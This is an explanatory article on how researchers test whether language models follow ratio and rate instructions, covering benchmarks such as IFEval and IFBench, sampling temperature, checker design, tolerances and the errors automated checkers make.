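# Testing whether language models hit a stated rate or ratio

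## What it means to ask a model for a ratio or a rate

A large language model is a program that continues text and has been trained further to follow instructions. Most instructions concern the subject or tone of a reply, but some state a quantity, such as a length, a number of bullet points, a share of the sentences, or a probability. Quantities suit researchers because a computer can count, so checking whether a model complied doesn't require subjective judgment. They also matter in practice to people who build software on these models. For instance, an exam writer needs the correct answers spread evenly over positions A to D, or pupils will learn to guess the most common letter. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) discusses this case, along with image collections whose people should match census figures for gender and ethnicity.

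Here are three requests of this sort:

- Write a reply that has two statements for every question.
- Flip a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and report the result.
- Write a list of 100 short biographies, half of them about women.

Each contains a proportion, but of a different thing, so a tester would have to look at something different in each case.

A ratio constraint is a requirement on a proportion inside one response. The request for statements and questions is an example, since it sets a proportion between two kinds of sentences in a single reply. A reply with ten statements and five questions passes, while one with ten statements and nine questions fails, and the tester needs only that reply to check.

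The coin request, by contrast, is a rate constraint, a requirement on how often something happens over many responses, so no single response can meet or break it. A model that replies "heads" may be following the instruction perfectly, or it may answer "heads" every time. A reply of "tails" doesn't show failure either, since a perfect sampler gives it three times in ten.

Evidence therefore has to come from repeated calls. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) use the term probabilistic instruction following for the task of choosing among given options so that, over many calls, each option appears with its stated probability. Their test sends the same prompt K times, reduces each reply to one of the options, and divides the counts by K. The resulting shares form the empirical distribution, which the tester compares with the target distribution, here 70% heads and 30% tails.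 A common measure of the gap is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. The calls must be independent, meaning separate requests with no shared context. The tester also has to allow for chance, since a coin with exactly a 70% chance of heads, flipped 100 times, lands heads between 61 and 79 times in about 95% of such runs.

The biographies are an in-between case. The model writes all 100 in one response, so a tester can count the women in it. But the model could also have written each biography on its own, and a person who asks for "half" may want either an exact count (50 out of 100) or a random sample in which every entry had an even chance of being about a woman. A fair random process gives exactly 50 women in 100 only about 8% of the time, so it would usually fail an exact count. A list that alternates between women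 and men would always pass, even though it isn't random. In batch generation, where a model produces many items one after another in a single response, a tester can check the share by counting, but needs to look at the order as well to tell whether the items behave like random draws.

Zhao and colleagues tested the same models on both versions. Their batch prompt asks for 1,000 numbers from a named distribution in one response, while their independent prompt, which they sent 1,000 times, asks for a single number. They also tested a pure rate constraint similar to the biographies request. Each of 1,000 separate calls had to describe one person wearing a coat, with 49.5% of the people male and 50.5% female across the whole set, so no single description could be judged right or wrong on gender.

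A reply may also include a claim that it meets the request. This claim is a self-report, meaning any statement in a model's output about its own text, behaviour or process. Finding out how far to trust it requires an independent count.

### How a model draws its words

Whether a model can satisfy a rate constraint depends on where the randomness in its output comes from. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains this with the phrase "So long and thanks for". Given that context, a model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In the example, "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software then uses a random number to pick a token according to those probabilities and adds it to the context. The model computes new probabilities, and the cycle repeats until the text ends.

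Temperature is a setting on this draw. The software divides the model's raw score for each token by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities, so low temperatures exaggerate the differences between tokens and high temperatures flatten them. In the textbook's chapter *Large Language Models*, which uses the same four words, "all" has its original probability of 0.44 at temperature 1, 0.59 at 0.5, and 0.95 at 0.1. At temperature 100, each of the four words has a probability of 0.25. As the temperature approaches zero, the procedure becomes greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token and so produces the same text every time from the same context.

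Suppose a model asked to flip a coin answers with a single token, giving "heads" a probability of 0.7 and "tails" 0.3. At temperature 1, independent calls will yield 70% heads in the long run. The same model yields about 84% heads at temperature 0.5, about 60% at temperature 2, and always heads under greedy decoding. A measured rate therefore describes a model at a particular setting, and is incomplete if the setting isn't reported. Testers cannot always choose the temperature. Misaki and Akiba mention recent reasoning models that do not let the user change it, and Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that requests that set it can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, a model from October 2026.

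Real replies can also span several tokens. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) points out that the random draw happens outside the model and selects tokens, whereas the user has asked for a rate of *actions*. "Move left" and "move right" begin with the same token, so the choice between them comes at the next one. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, it may already have settled on heads there. The probability of "heads" at the moment of answering is then very weak evidence about the 70%.

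The same mechanism explains why batch generation behaves differently from independent calls. Independent calls all start from an identical context, so nothing in the 57th call depends on the 56th. In a batch, the earlier items are part of the context and can shift the probabilities for the next one, so a run of men can make a woman more likely. *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (2026) compares the two methods on whole numbers from 0 to 99 and on the bell curve, using the small open model Llama-3.1-8B. Independent calls strayed far from the requested distribution. Batches came closer, but with high autocorrelation, which means that each number helps predict the ones after it. Even if a batch has the right shares, it is therefore rather weak evidence of what the model would do over 100 separate calls.

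### Checking a reply by program

When one response is enough to show whether a constraint was met, the usual tool is a checker, a program that takes a response and returns pass or fail. The best-known collection of checkers is IFEval, a benchmark from Google that Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) presented in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. Human graders were slow and expensive, and language models used as graders could make errors that nobody would notice. Zhou and colleagues avoided both problems by using only instructions that a short program can verify, such as "Write in more than 400 words" but not "Write with a funny tone".

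The test uses 25 constraint templates, including a minimum number of words, a given letter appearing N times, exactly N bullet points, and no commas. The researchers attached one to three of these to an ordinary request, used a language model to remove contradictory combinations and vary the phrasing, and then edited the results by hand, which left 541 prompts.

Even a simple checking program can produce a false fail, rejecting a reply that meets the constraint. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, a model is told to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake". The model may comply but put the sentence in bold, and the asterisks that mark bold text in the raw output then prevent an exact match. Zhou and colleagues therefore scored every reply twice. Strict scoring runs the checker on the raw reply. Loose scoring runs it on eight versions of the reply, one for each combination of three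 clean-up steps (strip the asterisks, drop the first line, drop the last line), including the unchanged reply. The reply passes loose scoring if any version passes.

Loose scoring drops the first line to remove openers such as "Sure, here it is:", but this also creates false passes, in which the checker accepts a response that breaks the constraint. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an overlong reply that meets its word limit once the first line is removed. The same can happen with ratios. If a reply has a one-line introduction followed by four statements and two questions, strict scoring counts the introduction as a fifth statement and fails the reply at 5:2, while loose scoring drops the line and passes it at 4:2. That pass seems fair, but loose scoring also passes a reply that has five statements and two questions, even when its first line is a statement that belongs to the answer.

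In 2023, strict and loose scoring on IFEval gave results a few points apart. GPT-4 followed every instruction in 76.9% of the prompts under strict scoring and 79.3% under loose scoring, while Google's smaller PaLM 2 S did so in 43.1% and about 47%. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, a benchmark that added ratio constraints such as two statements per question. By then, many small models scored above 80% on IFEval.

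IFEval's 25 templates include many counts but no ratios. Ratios would fit the scheme, since a program can check a ratio as easily as a count. A rate would not fit, because IFEval's checking function takes one response and one instruction, and it would have no correct value to return for the coin example.

### Pointwise and distributional constraints

The cleanest statement of the difference is older than IFEval and comes from work on training models, where nobody was prompting for anything. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, separated pointwise constraints, which every single output must satisfy, from distributional constraints, which fix an average over all the outputs a model might produce. They wrote both in the same form:

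E[φ(x)] = μ

Here x is a text drawn from the model, and φ(x) is 1 if the text has a given feature and 0 if it does not. E is the expected value, the long-run average over many draws, and μ is the target. In their example, every text has to be about sports, so that feature's target is 1, and half the texts have to mention a female character, so that feature's target is 0.5.

The coin is distributional in this sense, with φ equal to 1 for heads and μ equal to 0.7. The request for two statements per question is pointwise, even though it contains a proportion, because φ is the feature "this reply has a 2:1 ratio" and every reply must have it. An average share of one third questions across many replies therefore doesn't show that a model complied. A model that wrote only questions in a third of its replies and only statements in the rest would produce the same average while breaking the instruction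 every time.

Khalifa and colleagues then tried to move a real rate. They started from a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that had been trained further on Wikipedia biographies. About 7.4% of the biographies it wrote were about women, and the target was 50%. Many distributions over texts meet that target, so they looked for the one closest to the original model, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. You get that distribution by multiplying the probability of every biography of a woman by the same factor, then rescaling all the probabilities so they sum to 1. The factor has to be about 12.5, because out of 1,000 biographies, 74 are about women and 926 are about men, and 74 times 12.5 is 925.

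Using that solution is much harder than writing it down, because the factor applies to finished biographies and a language model produces one token at a time. Khalifa and colleagues therefore trained a new model to approximate the reweighted distribution, by repeatedly generating texts and raising the probability of those to which the solution gives more weight. The share of women rose to about 36%, roughly five times the starting point but still well short of half.

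This experiment changed GPT-2 itself. The model received no instruction about gender, and the 50% appeared only in the training objective. The tests by Zhao and colleagues, Misaki and Akiba, and Gu and colleagues leave the model unchanged and put the number in the prompt, so the model has to turn a written "70%" into a probability of 0.7 over its own outputs. The formula describes the goal in both settings, but the GPT-2 result doesn't show how well prompting works.

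### Some hard cases

Everyday instructions are rarely this precise. "Sometimes use a metaphor" gives no number, and it is unclear whether "sometimes" means in some parts of a reply or in some replies out of many. If it means some replies, any rate above 0% and below 100% satisfies it. A tester can confirm such a rate with one reply that contains a metaphor and one that doesn't, but no number of replies can rule it out, because even a thousand without a metaphor are compatible with a rate of one in ten thousand. Nobody who writes "sometimes" means a rate that low, but a tester who chooses a specific figure is testing a different instruction.

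"Use a metaphor in 10% of your sentences" is a ratio constraint, and it can be checked from a single reply if the reply is long enough. In a seven-sentence reply, the closest possible shares are 0% and 14%. The tester has to either set a tolerance, which is how far a reply can be from the stated value and still comply, or require a minimum length.

The instruction "use a metaphor in 10% of your replies" is a rate constraint. How a model can meet it depends on whether the replies share a context. In separate conversations, the model can't see its other replies, so it has to choose at random, or at least in a way that looks random from outside. In one long conversation, it can see its earlier replies and could reach 10% without randomness by using a metaphor in every tenth reply. Gu and colleagues tested something similar by having Gemini 2.5 Pro pick digits from 0 to 9 with all its previous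 draws listed in the prompt. The model picked the digits fairly evenly but tended to avoid the one it had just given, so its draws were not independent.

A target rate of 0% or 100% is a rule for every reply. *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2021) defines pointwise constraints as the case where each target is exactly 0 or 1. If φ can only be 0 or 1 and its average is exactly 1, the model can never produce a text where φ is 0. "Use a metaphor in 100% of your replies" therefore means "always use a metaphor", and one reply without a metaphor refutes it. Confirming it is harder, because a model that fails 3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of producing 100 replies without a failure. A target of 99% allows for some failures, so a single one doesn't refute it.

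Khalifa and colleagues set both kinds of target at once. They trained the biography model to write only about scientists, half of them women, and ended up with 74.7% scientists and 28.8% women. Any biography of a footballer in that output is an error by itself, but the large excess of men is an error only in the output as a whole.

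## How a program checks a ratio inside one response

IFBench, which Pyatkin and colleagues released in July 2025, has a group of ratio constraints, each with a program that checks it. The researchers built the benchmark because many models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 templates, learning those constraints without getting much better at following new ones.

The researchers therefore assembled 58 new constraints that a Python program could easily check, drawing partly on suggestions from people who use language models. The constraints fall into seven groups: count, ratio, words, sentence, format, custom and copy. Some are very hard, such as using only words whose length is a prime number. To make most of the prompts, the researchers added one or two constraints to a request from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They used only requests that WildChat had never released,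 so that no model could have trained on them, and human annotators checked that each constraint suited its request. The result is 300 prompts.

IFBench has two settings. In the single-turn setting, the request and the constraint arrive together. In the multi-turn setting, the model sees a request, a finished answer, and then a message asking it to rewrite the answer to meet the constraint. Rewriting can be much easier, but not for every model. After training on single-turn constraints, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 45.9% in the single-turn setting and 71.7% in the multi-turn one. The base model scored 55.8% and 50.0% after the same training.

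### The five constraints in the ratio group

These are the five, slightly reworded:

- Keep a 2:1 ratio of declarative to interrogative sentences (statements to questions).
- Balance the numbers of declarative, interrogative and exclamatory sentences.
- Keep stop words at or below a stated percentage of all words.
- Keep a stated percentage of trigram overlap with a reference text, within 2%.
- Answer in three sentences that have the same number of characters and use all different words.

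Only the 2:1 constraint states a ratio in the ordinary sense, with one number set against another. Balanced sentence types amount to a ratio of 1:1:1, although the instruction gives no figures. The stop-word and trigram constraints set a share, meaning a part of a whole. The task with three equal sentences contains no proportion, so it isn't really a ratio constraint. Its checker has to compare three lengths and then look for repeated words. An automated code review in *Add IFEval* (SandyYuan, 2026), which adapts the IFBench checkers for other software, found that the program compared the lengths but did not check for repeated words.

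A trigram is a run of three consecutive items in a text, either words or characters. IFBench's checker uses characters, according to *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that places IFBench's constraints inside longer conversations. Suppose the reference text is "the cat" and the reply is "the cat sat". Counting spaces, five of the reply's nine character trigrams also occur in the reference, so the overlap is 56%. But all five of the reference's trigrams occur in the reply, so dividing by the reference's total gives 100%. The instruction doesn't mention characters or specify which text's total to divide by.

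Xu and colleagues dropped this constraint from their benchmark, partly because the overlap depends mostly on the length of the reply. A long reply contains many trigrams that a short reference text lacks, whatever the model writes about. A writer probably could not aim for 30% overlap, give or take two points, without running the checker.

### Counting statements and questions

A checker for the 2:1 ratio has to split the reply into sentences, label each one, count the labels, divide one count by the other, and compare the result with 2. The simplest way to label a sentence is by its last character. A full stop marks a statement, a question mark marks a question, and the program ignores sentences that end in anything else.

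Here is an invented reply to someone who wants to grow tomatoes on a balcony, already split into its nine sentences:

| Sentence | Last character | Grammatical type |
|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes need at least six hours of sun a day. | . | statement |
| Does your balcony face south? | ? | question |
| If so, most varieties will do well there. | . | statement |
| Use a pot of at least 20 litres. | . | command |
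| Smaller pots dry out too fast in summer. | . | statement |
| Do you go away in July? | ? | question |
| A self-watering pot keeps the plant alive for a week. | . | statement |
| Feed it every fortnight once fruit appears. | . | command |
| Will you start from seed or buy a young plant? | ? | question |

Six sentences end in a full stop and three in a question mark. Six divided by three is two, so the reply passes.

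A stricter program might label the sentences by grammar. Two of the six sentences that end in a full stop are commands, which leaves four statements and three questions, so the reply would fail at 4:3. The punctuation rule still seems reasonable, because a person who asks for two statements per question probably doesn't mind a command being counted as a statement, and a program can recognise a full stop far more reliably than a command. But IFBench's instruction uses the word "declarative", which in grammar excludes commands, so a model that took the instruction literally could fail under the punctuation rule.

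If a reply contains no questions, dividing the number of statements by the number of questions will crash a program that doesn't handle division by zero. The program can avoid the division by testing whether the number of statements equals twice the number of questions. Because zero is twice zero, a bare list of plant names with no full stops or question marks would pass this test unless the program also requires at least one question.

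A reply can have an exact 2:1 ratio of statements to questions only if its number of counted sentences is a multiple of three, because q questions need 2q statements, which makes 3q sentences in total. A reply with nine counted sentences can have six statements and three questions, but with ten, the closest it can get is 7:3 or 6:4.

A single sentence at the end can therefore easily break the constraint. If the tomato reply ended with another question, such as "Would you like a list of varieties?", the ratio would change from 6:3 to 6:4 and the reply would fail. Ending with "Good luck!" wouldn't affect the ratio, because the program doesn't count exclamations. Under the constraint on balanced sentence types, however, the tomato reply would fail without any exclamations. An exact balance also requires the number of sentences to be a multiple of three, with a third of them ending in an exclamation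 mark.

Some requests suit these constraints badly, even though people checked the pairings. One prompt on Stanford AIMS Lab's *IFBench* page, which displays individual test items, asks for a proof about complete metric spaces with two statements for every question, but proofs consist almost entirely of statements. The reply on the page labels some of its own sentences as declarative or interrogative, and it fails the check.

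### How much tolerance to allow

Trigram overlap is the only one of the five constraints that comes with a tolerance. The 2:1 constraint gives none, so read literally, it requires an exact match. But most readers would accept 21 statements and 10 questions as 2:1. A tester who agrees has to decide how large a miss to allow and which quantity to measure it on, for example the share of questions, where the target is 33.3%, or the ratio itself, where the target is 2.

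| Statements : questions | Share of questions | Exact 2:1 | Share within 2 points | Share within 5 points | Ratio from 1.5 to 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 : 3 | 33.3% | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 7 : 3 | 30.0% | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| 6 : 4 | 40.0% | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| 11 : 6 | 35.3% | fail | pass | pass | pass |

The band from 1.5 to 2.5 is centered on a ratio of 2, which corresponds to 33.3% questions, but it accepts shares from 28.6% to 40%. It therefore leaves more room for extra questions than for missing ones.

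The tolerance also affects which response lengths can pass. When the number of counted sentences, n, is not a multiple of three, the closest possible share of questions misses one third by 1/(3n), which is 3.3 percentage points at ten sentences. With a tolerance of five points, every length from seven sentences up can therefore pass, while a tolerance of two points requires either at least 17 sentences or a multiple of three.

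A fixed percentage tolerance becomes generous in long replies. A reply with 60 counted sentences should have 20 questions, and a tolerance of five percentage points accepts 17 to 23. A tester could instead let the count be off by a fixed number of sentences, which is lenient for short replies and strict for long ones. Either choice is defensible if the tester makes it before seeing the results. Stating the tolerance in the prompt, as IFBench does for trigram overlap, would also be fairer.

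### A stop-word cap with two word lists

A stop word is a very common word, such as "the", "of" or "and", that carries little meaning on its own. To check a limit on the percentage of stop words in a reply, a program counts the words that appear on a list of stop words, divides by the total number of words, and compares the result with the limit.

The verdict depends on the list, and there is no standard one. Take a cap of 40% and this reply of 20 words:

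> You can grow tomatoes on a sunny balcony, but they will need large pots and plenty of water in July.

A short list might contain only articles, prepositions and conjunctions. It would match six of the reply's 20 words ("on", "a", "but", "and", "of" and "in"), or 30%, so the reply passes. A longer list that included pronouns and auxiliary verbs would also match "you", "can", "they" and "will", raising the share to 50%, and the same reply fails. No sensible tolerance would cover a difference of 20 points, so the tester has to publish the list.

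The IFBench prompt gives the model a percentage but no list, so it is safer for the model to stay well below the cap. It can do this by writing in a telegraphic style. "Grow tomatoes: sunny balcony, large pots, plenty of water" has nine words and only one match on either list, which is 11%. A cap is much easier to satisfy than an exact ratio, because every value below it passes and the reply can be any length. The text may become unpleasant to read, but the checker doesn't measure that.

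### Pass or fail, or a score in between

A checker that returns only pass or fail gives the same result for seven statements and three questions as for ten statements and no questions. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, August 2026) introduced a benchmark with 36 constraint types. The program for each type returns a pass-or-fail verdict and a score from 0 to 1 that measures how close the reply came. For example, a 48-word reply fails a request for exactly 50 words but scores about 0.96.

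The same arithmetic works for ratios. The score is one minus the difference between the actual and target shares, divided by the target share. If one third of the sentences should be questions, a reply with seven statements and three questions scores 0.9, one with six statements and four questions scores 0.8, and one with only statements scores 0.

Across the 15 models Vasileva tested, the scores were much higher than the pass rates. Llama 3.1 405B passed 46.4% of individual checks, but its average score was 74.6%. GPT-5.5, the strongest model, passed 79.8% and had an average score of 87.2%. Vasileva calls this difference the comprehension-maintenance gap, and interprets a large gap as a sign that the model understood the constraint but couldn't keep to it.

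For some constraints, a partial score may not show that the model understood or attempted the task. Suppose a model ignores a 40% stop-word cap and writes ordinary prose with 50% stop words. It exceeds the cap by 10 percentage points, a quarter of the target, so it would score 0.75 by the arithmetic above. By contrast, a model that ignored the 2:1 ratio and wrote only statements would score 0. A partial score is therefore evidence of an attempt only if it is higher than the same model's score on the same request without the constraint.

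Which figure to use depends on the purpose. If a website rejects any text over its length limit, a near miss is still a failure, so the pass rate is the right measure. The score is more useful for revising a prompt, since it separates a model that is always one sentence off from one whose output doesn't follow the ratio at all.

Partial credit sometimes refers instead to the fraction of a prompt's constraints that the reply met, which is how SandyYuan uses it. A reply that meets one of two constraints gets 0.5, whether it missed the other by one sentence or by fifty. By contrast, *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses programs that give each formatting or wording constraint its own score between 0 and 1, in prompts with up to 20 constraints.

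### Several constraints at once

Vasileva mainly studies what happens as the number of constraints in a prompt grows. The benchmark's prompts each contain between one and twelve constraints. One prompt asks for a short essay on renewable energy that avoids the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs, contains no word longer than eight characters, and includes the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind".

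The models passed 70.7% of prompts that had a single constraint. With eight constraints, they met each one about 41% of the time but met all eight in 5.7% of replies. The share of replies in which GPT-5.5 met every constraint fell below 50% at seven constraints, and 12 of the 15 models fell below 50% at three or fewer.

Multiplication explains much of this fall. If a model meets each constraint with probability 0.8, and its failures are independent, it meets all eight with probability 0.8 to the eighth power, or about 17%. Vasileva measured how often pairs of constraints failed together and found an average correlation of only 0.067, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always fail together.

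But the pooled figures don't fit that account very well. Eight independent constraints at 41% each would all hold in fewer than one reply in a thousand, far below 5.7%. Part of the difference probably comes from averaging over very unequal models, since the strong ones produce most of the complete successes. Xu and colleagues found another cause, which is that some tasks make every constraint in them harder, so failures cluster in those tasks. All 14 of their models did better than independence predicts, by about three points with two constraints and six points with three. Even so, their models on average passed only about a third of the tasks with one constraint, a fifth of those with two, and an eighth of those with three.

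Some combinations of constraints are impossible. A reply made up only of statements and questions can't have exactly ten sentences and an exact 2:1 ratio between the two, because ten isn't a multiple of three. Vasileva's software checks for contradictions before it accepts a prompt, and at twelve constraints it rejects about 98% of the combinations it draws. Compatible constraints may still depend on the same feature of the text, so a model that adds a sentence to fix the ratio may break a limit on length.

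Vasileva also found that with each added constraint, constraints on structure lost about twice as large a share of their initial pass rate as constraints on wording. Pass rates fell most steeply when a model had to keep track of something throughout the reply. A 2:1 ratio seems to be that kind of constraint, since every new statement or question changes it. Telling the models to plan before writing did not raise the number of constraints they could handle. Letting them correct a finished reply, or giving them five attempts, raised it by one or two.

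### Scores on IFBench and on ratios alone

Most leading models scored below 50% on IFBench in mid-2025. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was the clear exception. By June 2026, the best scores listed in *IFBench Benchmark* by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, were above 80%.

| Model | IFBench score | Date | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 37.3% | 2025 | Pyatkin and colleagues |
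| Claude 4 Sonnet | 42.3% | 2025 | Pyatkin and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.3% | 2025 | Pyatkin and colleagues |
| o3 | 69.3% | 2025 | Pyatkin and colleagues |
| MiniMax-M3 | 82.9% | June 2026 | Artificial Analysis |
| Grok 4.20 (Reasoning) | 82.9% | June 2026 | Artificial Analysis |
| Grok 4.3 (Medium) | 83.3% | June 2026 | Artificial Analysis |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning off | 55.0% | November 2026 | Xu and colleagues |

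The same three models led Artificial Analysis' list in November 2026, which may only mean that the list lacks the newest models. The top two are 0.4 points apart, or about one prompt out of 300, so their order means very little. Xu and colleagues put the margin of error at about 5.6 points either way for a score near 45%.

Testers also use different settings. Pyatkin and colleagues generally report loose scoring at temperature 0, and count a prompt as passed only if the reply meets all of the prompt's constraints. Liquid AI, another AI company, also specifies loose scoring in its test description, *IFBench*, but averages five replies per prompt at temperature 0.6. In Xu and colleagues' test, Gemma 4 31B scored 55.0% with loose scoring and 51.0% with strict scoring.

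Letting a model reason before it answers seems to make a larger difference. On ComplexIF, turning reasoning on raised Qwen3.5 27B's score from 22.3% to 37.6%, but replies grew from about 700 tokens to more than 5,000. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model uses the extra text to plan for the constraints and check them. This is hard to reconcile with Vasileva's finding that planning alone didn't help, unless most of the benefit comes from drafting and checking. For a ratio, at least, a model that can count the sentences in a draft has a clear advantage over one that has to get the ratio right the first time.

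A model's total IFBench score doesn't show how well it handles ratios. If each constraint appears equally often, the five ratio constraints account for roughly 26 of the 300 prompts, or a few more if many prompts carry two constraints. A model could fail all of them and still score about 90%. Pyatkin and colleagues report separate results for the count, format, words and sentence groups, but not for the ratio group.

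Xu and colleagues report the ratio group separately, on their own multi-turn tasks. The 14 models they tested met its constraints 51.7% of the time on average, ranging from 40.5% to 73.7%. It was one of the two easiest groups for every model, while the sentence group averaged only 19.7%. This is surprising if constraints that need continuous tracking are the most fragile.

Task selection may partly explain the 51.7% average pass rate. Xu and colleagues kept only tasks that GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 had solved within eight attempts, then removed those involving trigram overlap. The remaining constraints in the group include the stop-word cap, which a terse reply can satisfy without counting. Because the average covers both the cap and the 2:1 ratio, the pass rate for the ratio alone could be well above or below 51.7%.

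## When the checker is wrong

A checker can run without an error and still give a misleading result. It may not measure what the instruction describes, for example if it counts the full stop in "approx." as the end of a sentence. The instruction may be ambiguous or impossible to follow. Or the checker may apply a clear instruction correctly and pass a useless reply, such as one that meets its quota of questions by repeating "Is that so?".

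These faults need different repairs. A programmer can fix the code, and a tester can rewrite a bad instruction. But when a useless reply meets the constraint, the checker is working as intended, and the tester has to measure something else as well.

### Programs that miscount

The simple checker for two statements per question splits a reply at full stops and question marks. But writers also put full stops in abbreviations, and in casual text they often leave out question marks. Either habit can produce errors in both directions:

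| Actual statements : questions | Complication | Program's count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 : 3 | A statement contains "approx." | 7 : 3 | false fail |
| 5 : 3 | A statement contains "approx." | 6 : 3 | false pass |
| 6 : 3 | A question ends in a full stop | 7 : 2 | false fail |
| 5 : 4 | A question ends in a full stop | 6 : 3 | false pass |

False fails are probably more common than false passes. A single miscount breaks an exact 2:1 ratio, so one abbreviation is enough to fail a compliant reply. A false pass occurs only when the miscount happens to cancel the reply's error exactly. With a cap on stop words, a small miscount is less likely to change the result, because it matters only when the reply is close to the cap.

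A tester can give the program a list of common abbreviations, or reword the instruction to describe what the program counts. *CAPITU* (Bonás, Malaquias Junior and colleagues, 2026) presents a Brazilian Portuguese benchmark with 59 types of instruction. One of them bans question marks rather than questions, which a program can check exactly. But the benchmark counts sentences by splitting at terminal punctuation, so an abbreviation could still add a sentence to the count.

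IFEval had a simpler bug: one prompt requires the character "#" at least four times, but the function that counts characters supported only the letters a to z. Dong, Zhang and colleagues found the bug while building IFEval++, an extended version of the benchmark with ten variants of every prompt, and rewrote the function to accept any character (*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, 2025).

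### Instructions at fault

Faulty code is one of four classes of flaw that Dong and colleagues list in IFEval. The other three concern the prompts and their settings:

- **Contradictory settings:** a prompt requires the letter "o" at least six times, while the checker's settings require it fewer than six times.
- **Typing errors:** a prompt asks for exactly six asterisks between two tables, then shows seven.
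- **Incompatible constraints:** a prompt tells the model to repeat a request word for word, including its commas, and to avoid commas.

For the letter "o" prompt, the checker fails every reply that obeys the prompt and passes every reply that doesn't. Dong and colleagues fixed this by changing the prompt to match the settings.

The list of revised prompts covers 49 of 541, or 9%. Of those revisions, 29 only add that the reply should be in English, because the checker for replies in all capitals or all lowercase assumed English and the prompts hadn't mentioned it. Most models would have answered in English anyway, so these 29 revisions probably changed few verdicts.

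Ratio checks can fail in the same way. Suppose a prompt asks for two statements per question and bans question marks. A checker that identifies questions by their question marks will count none in any reply that follows the ban, so no ordinary reply can pass both checks.

Ambiguity is harder to spot, because the instruction looks fine until someone has to apply it. For example, the request for two statements per question doesn't specify whether headings and bullet points that are not full sentences count as statements. Xu and colleagues give a real example from a different constraint, which required the last word of each sentence to be the first word of the next. Claude Opus 4.6 ended one sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light", and the checker rejected the reply. Xu and colleagues treat this as a failure of precise control, which is a fair reading, but a person might well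 have accepted the reply.

Combining instructions at random produces many impossible prompts. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) combined up to 20 instructions from a pool of 22 and tested all 231 possible pairs. Fifteen pairs were logically impossible, such as "at most 50 words" with "at least 150 words". The instruction to reply in JSON was incompatible with nine others, most of which require headings or lists that JSON doesn't allow.

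The impossible pairs that Anand and Chattaraj list also limit scores on the longest prompts. Removing all 15 conflicts requires dropping at least four of the 22 instructions, but a prompt with 20 instructions leaves out only two, so it always contains at least one impossible pair. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed about 60% of the instructions at that length, but no model could have followed all of them. Anand and Chattaraj kept these prompts on purpose because people don't check real prompts for consistency either.

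A pass rate of zero doesn't prove that a prompt is impossible. One of IFBench's constraints asks for a story of 26 sentences that begin with the letters A to Z in order. Twelve of the 14 models that Xu and colleagues tested failed it in all 369 attempts. The other two, both Gemini models, succeeded in 6 of 62 attempts, and even one genuine success would have shown that the constraint was very hard but possible.

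Dong and colleagues make a similar argument for IFEval++. GPT-5 passed all ten variants of 78.4% of the prompts, so most of the test cases must be feasible. This argument only works against false fails, though, because models would also score well on a checker that passes everything.

### Useless replies that pass

If an instruction asks for two statements per question, a reply can meet it with ten ordinary statements followed by "Is that so?" five times. Any sensible checker will pass this reply, and correctly, because it has the required ratio. An audit that compares the checker's verdicts with a careful human count would therefore find no error. The person who wrote the instruction presumably wanted questions that belong to the text, but didn't specify that.

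Bonás and colleagues illustrate the same weakness with a request for an 80-word summary of a novel. A model could write the Portuguese word for "summary" 80 times and get full marks. It could also meet a minimum number of adverbs by repeating one adverb. Their checker for word endings would accept invented words, as long as they end in the right letters.

As a safeguard, CAPITU offers an optional second score. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rates the coherence of each reply from 0 to 1, and the final score is

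(2 × compliance + coherence) / 3

The formula gives 0.67 to a reply that follows every instruction but makes no sense, and 0.33 to a coherent reply that breaks its only instruction. The penalty for nonsense is too small. Multiplying the scores for instruction-following and coherence would give both replies 0, which seems closer to how a user would judge them.

The coherence score also made little difference. All 18 models averaged between 91% and 99%, and Bonás and colleagues suspect that the judge isn't discriminating enough. They did not compare its ratings with human ones. The scores could also be high because the models wrote sensible replies.

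### What audits have found

People have to label a sample of replies themselves and compare their labels with the checker's to find out how often it errs. The audits of instruction-following checkers are small, and in most of the errors they report, the checker failed a reply that had followed the instruction.

Bonás and colleagues audited 100 cases by hand and found eight false fails and no false passes. False fails can't be equally common for every model. GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning failed only 1.5% of CAPITU's single-turn prompts, so at most 1.5% of its replies can be false fails. Models that often add headings and bold text are more likely to be failed wrongly. Under loose scoring, which allows such extras, Claude Haiku 4.5's pass rate rose from 73.5% to 84.0%, while that of GPT-5.2 with reasoning stayed at 98.5%.

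Checker errors can change a ranking when they affect some models more than others. Sabiazinho-4 is a Portuguese model from Maritaca AI, where most of the CAPITU researchers work. It scored 87.0% under both strict and loose scoring, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 86.0% under strict scoring and 93.0% under loose scoring. Claude Sonnet 4.5 therefore ranks higher only if a stray heading doesn't count as a violation.

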